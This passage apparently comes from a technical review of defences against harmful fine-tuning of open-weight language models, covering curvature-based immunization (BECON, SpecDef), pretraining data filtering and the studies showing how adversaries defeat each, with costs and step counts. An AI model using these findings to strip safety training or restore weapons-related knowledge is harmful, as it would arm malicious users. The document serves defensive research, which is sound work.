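| Model and stand-in for the harmful task | Harmful κ multiplied by | Ordinary κ multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, house prices | 18.9 | 0.05 |
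| Linear model, handwritten digits | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18 (image network), car models | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| ViT (image transformer), car models | 7.9 | 0.32 |

The method worked as designed, though the increases for the two neural networks were modest. Immunization also cut ResNet18's accuracy on its original task from 68.2% to 62.4%, while ViT's rose by one point. All these tests assume that the adversary trains only the last layer by gradient descent. A linear layer with squared error can also be solved exactly without gradient steps, so a high condition number slows gradient descent but doesn't make the task impossible.

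### Why the gradient must be small too

The convergence bound limits how much of the distance can remain after t steps. As Nguyen, Le and colleagues point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a bound that falls slowly doesn't prove that training is slow. Take the loss

500x² + ½y²

which has κ = 1,000. From x = 1, y = 0, the loss is 500 and a single step of size 0.001 reaches the minimum. From x = 0, y = 31.6, the loss is also about 500, but the same step size takes about 2,300 steps to cut it to 1%. The gradient has a length of 1,000 at the first point and only 31.6 at the second. A high condition number is therefore necessary for slow training at a well-chosen learning rate, but not sufficient.

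Nguyen and colleagues derive bounds from both sides. Write Δₜ for how far the loss is above its minimum after t steps, gᵢ for the length of the gradient at step i, and η for the learning rate. If κ is greater than 2 and η lies between 1/(κσmax) and 2/σmax, then

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^(t+1) · Δ₀ + A · Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(t−i) · gᵢ²

Δₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t+1)) · Δ₀ − B · Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t−i)) · gᵢ²

with A = (σmaxη − 1)²/(2σmax) and B = (η − 1/(κσmax))(1 − 1/κ²). A similar lower bound covers smaller learning rates. The sums run from i = 0 to t. The published version starts at i = 1, apparently by mistake, since the lower bound would then fail after one step from x = 1, y = 0.

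The second inequality can show that training is slow. Starting from the point with y = 31.6, the loss after one step must be at least 497.5, and it is actually 499.0. Starting from the point with x = 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound allows the loss to fall to zero, and it does. To keep the lower bound high, the defender needs a large κ and small gradients along the whole path. Flatness along the path does not allow larger steps, because high curvature in other directions makes them unstable.

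A model can have a small gradient on the harmful task and still be far from learning it. Under the same assumptions, a gradient of norm g guarantees only that the loss is within g²/(2σmin) of its minimum. With g = 0.01, this limit is 0.00005 if σmin = 1, but 0.5 if σmin = 0.0001. The limit follows from the inequality behind the PL* condition, and the defence works by making the constant in that inequality, σmin, tiny.

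Such a plateau is hard to create in a model that firmly refuses, because the cross-entropy on harmful answers is steepest as a function of the scores when fine-tuning starts. The gradient with respect to the weights can be small only if small weight changes barely move the scores in the direction that reduces the cross-entropy. The defender therefore has to bring the model close to a failure of transversality for harmful answers.

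Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, adds two kinds of term to ordinary refusal training. The first kind penalizes the drop in harmful loss after a small step, much as Booster does, which makes the gradient smaller. The second kind raises the largest curvature and lowers the smallest. BECON estimates these curvatures from squared gradients on small groups of harmful examples, which takes little compute. The aims partly conflict, because one term enlarges some of the gradients that another shrinks.

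To test the parts separately, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary tasks with 20% harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the share of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model judged harmful:

| Preparation before fine-tuning | Mathematics task | Sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 24% | 36% |
| Curvature terms only | 20% | 12% |
| Plateau term only | 9–10% | 13% |
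| BECON (both) | 4% | 11% |

Combining plateaus with high curvature clearly helped on mathematics, but on the sentiment task either part alone did nearly as well as both. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the curvature terms alone did better on mathematics than full BECON. The experiments therefore support using plateaus and high curvature, but not the claim that a defence always needs both.

A defence for open weights has to withstand training on nothing but harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with adapters on Llama-2-7B:

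| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 51.9% | 52.5% |

RepNoise's low figure after 20 passes seems to have been luck. Over three runs with different random seeds, it averaged 32%, compared with 26% for BECON. After 100 passes, all four defences had failed to about the same degree, which is why Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. BECON and Booster performed similarly throughout, so the curvature terms seem to have added little in this setting.

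BECON also slowed the recovery of knowledge after unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. An unlearned Zephyr-7B model scored 26% on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge related to weapons. After retraining on 60 examples, it scored 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

### Unchanged outputs, much higher curvature

Rosati and colleagues raise curvature without changing the model's behaviour by reparameterizing it, which means writing the same function with different parameter values. Suppose a model's two outputs are simply its parameters u and v, and the developer replaces u with s, where u = 1,000 × s. The outputs stay the same, but under squared error the loss curves a million times more in s than in v. Gradient descent is then unstable at step sizes above 0.000002, and at a step size of 0.000001 it takes about 4.6 million steps to cut the error in v to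 1% of its starting value.

In a neural network, a large weight in one layer raises the curvature for weights in other layers. In the product abc, for instance, the slope with respect to a is bc, which changes by b for every unit change in c. Rosati and colleagues prove a matrix version of this for common network designs. They show that the largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring parts of the network. These factors can be small if the parts are poorly aligned, so a large singular value does not guarantee high curvature.

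Their method, spectral deformation or SpecDef, multiplies a few singular values in selected matrices by a factor α and compensates elsewhere so that the outputs do not change. This takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. If α is large enough, ordinary learning rates make training diverge, while stable learning rates produce updates too small to register in the computer's number format.

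They compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simulated adversary tried to reach 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the same kind of weapons-related biology test. For some of the defences, the table gives the average number of steps this took at whichever of the five tested learning rates needed the fewest. ELM, RMU, NPO and GradDiff are unlearning methods.

| Defence | Accuracy before retraining | Fewest steps to 60% |
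|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 40 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |

Of the earlier defences, pretraining on filtered data withstood harmful fine-tuning the longest, at 126 steps. Each of the others failed in fewer than 100 steps, a trivial amount of training, with at least one learning rate.

When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef to the ELM model with α = 10,000, no run recovered the knowledge. Training damaged the model's general language ability within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and test accuracy stayed between 17% and 20%. They count this collapse as a success, which is reasonable because a broken model is of little use to an adversary. Three optimizers that take curvature into account also failed to get round the defence once α was high enough.

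However, a multiplier that is too small can speed up harmful fine-tuning. On a 20-billion-parameter model, reaching 60% took 580 steps without SpecDef at the lowest learning rate tested. With α = 1,000, it took only 16, though general language ability suffered in at least one run. Higher curvature usually comes with larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it remains stable. With α = 10,000, all runs diverged. Since a weak version of this defence could be worse than none, a developer would have to test each defended model before release.

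Even with α at one billion, the defence changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than one percentage point. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.1 points, and the score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, fell by 1.0.

### A limit on controlling speed

These results assume an adversary who doesn't respond to the defence. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an adversary who understands the defence can restore fast training, with an overhead that grows linearly with model size. Strengthening the defence helps only slowly, because this overhead grows with the logarithm of α, so squaring α roughly doubles it.

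They measured the overhead on SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained not to answer harmful requests. Without SpecDef, ten fine-tuning steps removed this safeguard. With SpecDef applied to every layer, restoring fast training required a model about 4 times as large for α = 100,000, and 10 times as large for α = 10 million. With the larger α, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase in model size would be a serious obstacle for someone with a single graphics card and a large model, but not for a well-funded organization.

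The proof has two parts. The first shows that, under certain assumptions, a defender can raise curvature without limit and keep the outputs unchanged only by altering the weight matrices. The second shows that an adversary can undo such alterations at the stated cost. A successful defence would have to escape at least one of the following assumptions:

- The inputs are bounded, and the parts of the network between the weight matrices have limited slopes and curvature.
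- The defence leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the dangerous ability is still there.
- The defence works only by making training slower.
- The adversary can read all the weights and change both them and the network's structure.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that their result applies to any open-weight method that tries to maximize training time, which is broader than what they prove. The theorem does not strictly cover BECON, because BECON changes the model's outputs slightly and relies partly on small gradients. The evidence against BECON comes from experiments, in which it too failed after enough training.

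The last assumption doesn't hold on a hosted fine-tuning service, where customers supply data but can't change the network's structure. The provider can also limit the learning rate and the number of steps. Slowing harmful training is therefore more useful there than for a downloadable model, and BECON's best results came from tests of the hosted setting.

### The price for legitimate users

SpecDef blocks fine-tuning on any data. Users could not adapt a protected model to a new language or a company's documents, which is a common reason to choose an open model. They also could not add their own safeguards or repair a fault in the existing ones. Rosati and colleagues suggest using the method to prevent accidental loss of safety, but for now it also prevents useful training.

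Attempts to quantize a protected model, meaning to store its weights with fewer bits, destroyed its numerical stability. This stops one simple attack, but people also quantize models for ordinary reasons, such as running them on a laptop. Protecting every layer also makes a model larger, even if nobody attacks it. SmolLM2 grew from about 360 million to 876 million parameters.

BECON interferes less with ordinary training. After fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, the protected Llama-2-7B scored 93.5% on sentiment, against 93.9% for the unprotected model. It scored higher on news classification (88.5% against 84.1%) and lower on mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%). Its general abilities declined somewhat, and its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. A developer might accept these losses for strong protection, but BECON's protection disappears with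 longer training.

Rosati and colleagues hope that future methods will slow training only on particular kinds of data. In the linear case, the ratio M/m limits how selective such a method can be. If harmful and harmless data vary in similar ways, the defender has to slow training on both or neither. Nonlinear networks may separate the two kinds of data better, but an adversary can choose harmful examples that resemble harmless ones.

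### What other approaches would need to show

Rosati and colleagues recommend looking at traditional security methods instead. One is hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, so that a developer could supply the weights only to approved programs. Another is functional encryption, which lets the holder of a key compute a particular function of encrypted data without seeing the data. They also mention model compilation, which might turn a model into a program whose weights are hard to extract or edit.

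These methods would try to keep the adversary from getting editable weights, so the speed of gradient descent would no longer matter. Their designers would have to show that the protection holds against someone who knows the whole design, and state what it relies on, such as a hard mathematical problem or a tamper-proof chip. The protected model would also have to run fast. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and encryption that turned each operation into 1,000 would raise this to 16 trillion.

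Even if a model's weights were hidden, an adversary could still distil it by training an unprotected model on its answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists weight protection in trusted hardware as a measure against both extraction and distillation, but such protection can hinder distillation only if it also restricts how people use the outputs. Adversaries could also give a model dangerous documents to work from, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that tamper-resistant safeguards against this do not yet exist.

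A protected model might also no longer be open in the usual sense. If it runs only on approved hardware and can be trained only in approved ways, its users depend on the developer much as customers of a hosted service do.

Architectural safeguards would try to build protection into the network itself while keeping the weights open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls them essential but describes the work as early-stage and technically demanding. A convincing design would have to make the dangerous ability hard to separate from the safeguard, so that removing one damages the other. Researchers would need to test it against adversaries who can replace parts of the network as well as retrain it, and compare the resources needed to remove the safeguard with those needed to build a similar model from scratch.

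## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also make harmful behaviour harder to reach by filtering documents on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns the facts it would need. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model for harm has to supply the missing facts as well as remove the refusals.

### Refusals and facts

The kernel formula for unseen prompts shows how different these two jobs can be. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 dangerous questions, with a refusal score of 1 on each, and any two of the questions overlap by 0.9 because the model refuses them all for much the same reason. Training on one question until its score is 0 lowers the score on each of the others to 0.1.

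Now suppose the model wouldn't refuse any of the 1,000 questions but doesn't know the answers, which are unrelated facts with an overlap of only 0.01. If a correct answer scores 1, teaching the model one fact raises its score on each of the others from 0 to 0.01, so someone who wants all the answers has to find nearly all of them first. These overlaps are invented, but the first case fits Peng and colleagues' finding that ten harmful examples removed most of Llama 2's refusals.

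Filtering could protect a model by making the training data expensive to obtain, or by increasing the number of training steps needed to learn a fact once the fine-tuner has it. Most of the dispute is about the second effect, which is less clear because the kernel does not depend on the targets.

### Deep Ignorance

In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in whether their training data included documents related to biological threats.

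The stronger of the two filters dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The other filter sent suspicious documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which let about half of them through. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

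O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not decline.

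The filtered models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on threat-related biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

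In the earlier comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the model with filtered pretraining took 126 steps to reach a fixed test score at the fastest learning rate. That measure differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a single learning rate for its main runs.

The protection fails when somebody puts the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. A more capable model might get more out of the passage than that person would, but experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot test this.

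Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and after safety training they are sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can emerge without any particular document.

### Recovery time and information

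If a model has never seen the dangerous material, it might seem that fine-tuning must take a long time to teach it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved in October that this does not follow. They define the recovery time as

τ(θ) = the smallest t for which the expected loss at θₜ is at most ε

Here θ stands for the released weights, θₜ for the weights after t updates, and ε for a loss low enough to count as success. The loss is measured on the fine-tuner's data, and the recovery time is infinite if the loss never reaches ε. Recovery time depends on the training method, so a guarantee against a range of methods has to hold for the fastest of them.

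The measure of knowledge here is mutual information, which is how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the two are independent. If developers exclude a dangerous dataset and everything they train on is independent of it, the weights have zero mutual information with that dataset.

Their counterexample has one trainable number, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always outputs zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The squared-error loss is

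½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1, where the loss is zero. The recovery time is therefore one step, even though the developer never trained a on any harmful data. Any guarantee that depends only on information has to cover this model, so it cannot promise more than one step.

The tangent kernel explains why recovery is fast. Training can move the two outputs, a and −a, in only one direction, but the correct answers lie in that direction, so transversality holds without full rank. If the output is abX instead, the release a = 0, b = 1 also recovers in one step, but at a = 0, b = 0 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves. Both releases output zero for every input, so information can't be used to distinguish the fast case from the stuck one.

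A model can also contain all the information and recover no faster. In another of their examples, the model is a single number θ that starts at 0. One harmful example has a target of +1 or −1, and all the safe examples have a target of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the time needed to bring the loss on the harmful example down to 0.01 is:

| Harmful example in pretraining | Released value of θ | Updates to recover |
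|---|---|---|
| Last | ±0.1 | 18 |
| Followed by 50 safe examples | about ±0.0005 | 19 |
| Left out | 0 | 19 |

In the first two rows, the sign of θ reveals the harmful target exactly, but this saves at most one update.

These are very simple tasks. The one-step model already has the right feature, and a single example can teach it the whole rule. Unrelated facts are different, because a fine-tuner cannot teach the model a fact that is missing from the training data and does not follow from what the model knows. The theorem's recovery time is for a fine-tuner who already has the data, so it does not account for how hard the data are to get. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering may slow recovery in practice, and that their result concerns only what information alone can guarantee.

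### Deep Ignorance in other coordinates

They then tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. As the previous section explained, reparameterization can change the speed of training without changing anything a model outputs. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the strongly filtered model in a form that trains faster and the unfiltered model in a form that trains slower. They fine-tuned each version on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and held back another 100 for testing. The table shows averages over three runs of 293 updates:

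| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, in faster coordinates | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, in slower coordinates | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The last row shows that a change of coordinates can also make a model look more tamper-resistant than filtering did, without removing any data. A slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

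The paper goes further and calls the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the model was written. The held-out questions don't support that, because rewriting the filtered model narrowed its accuracy gap with the unfiltered one from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0, leaving more than a third of the gap. With only 100 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about five points, so the remaining gap could be negligible or substantial.

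The comparison is also uneven. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest forms of the filtered and unfiltered models, but the paper tested the unfiltered model only as released and in slower coordinates. If rewriting can also speed up the unfiltered model, filtering would regain some of its advantage.

The experiment covered one pair of models and one short training budget, and did not repeat the original test with 305 million tokens of scientific text. Learning to answer a multiple-choice test is much easier than learning to do laboratory work. The experiment also used the full test, which includes guessable questions, and the filtered model's 45.3% on the held-out questions is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer.

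O'Brien and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that other kinds of tampering would probably work better than the ones they tried. Two months before the challenge, Casper, O'Brien and others published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which treats filtering and other changes to training data as an open research problem.

### The price of putting knowledge back

The computing cost of overcoming the original result was always low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data are available. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

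They expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Assembling truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. But they also note that nobody knows how good such a dataset has to be for fine-tuning to work.

Filtering offers much less protection when the missing data are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80 in computing time.

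A developer can do more than leave documents out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the loss on those documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The figures are in millions of tokens, and RMU is the unlearning method mentioned earlier, applied here to the filtered model:

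| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, recovery took 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression had limited side effects. In biology, the subject closest to medicine, it raised the loss on correct answers to questions by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

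The result also supports the argument that the information in a model's weights is separate from its recovery time. Suppression trains the model on the forbidden documents in reverse, so its weights depend on them in a way that a purely filtered model's do not. Yet the suppressed model took much longer to recover than the filtered one.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. When filtering was the only defense, 0.10 million tokens undid it, about 1/3,000 of what the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since the ability to predict medical text is probably easier to recover than the ability to answer specialized questions.

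It is not clear whether missing knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. In the protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size. In the medical experiments, the number of tokens needed fell slightly with model size when Glarou and Jaggi filtered out whole documents, rose from 0.16 million to 0.23 million when they removed individual medical words, and rose much more steeply when they used suppression.

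### Related knowledge fills the gaps

After a filter removes documents about a subject, a model may still learn part of that subject from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues measured this for one task, predicting the effects of mutations. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved at the task on viral proteins by 36% as much as models trained on unfiltered data.

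O'Brien and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject, and so better at guessing.

The largest example is Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training scaled up, although nobody was training it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

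Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's internal hacking test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of this, since someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it already knows much of what they need to attack it. The 9.5-point drop may still understate the effect of the removal, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

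Maier describes the removal as covering only the later stages of training, so the model still had whatever the underlying Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. This was therefore not a clean test of pretraining filtering. The scores also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to regain the lost 9.5 points.

Moonshot said it wanted only to keep its open weights from pushing the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). DeepSeek reports that its rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than the released K3.1 Pro but less than the version Moonshot held back.
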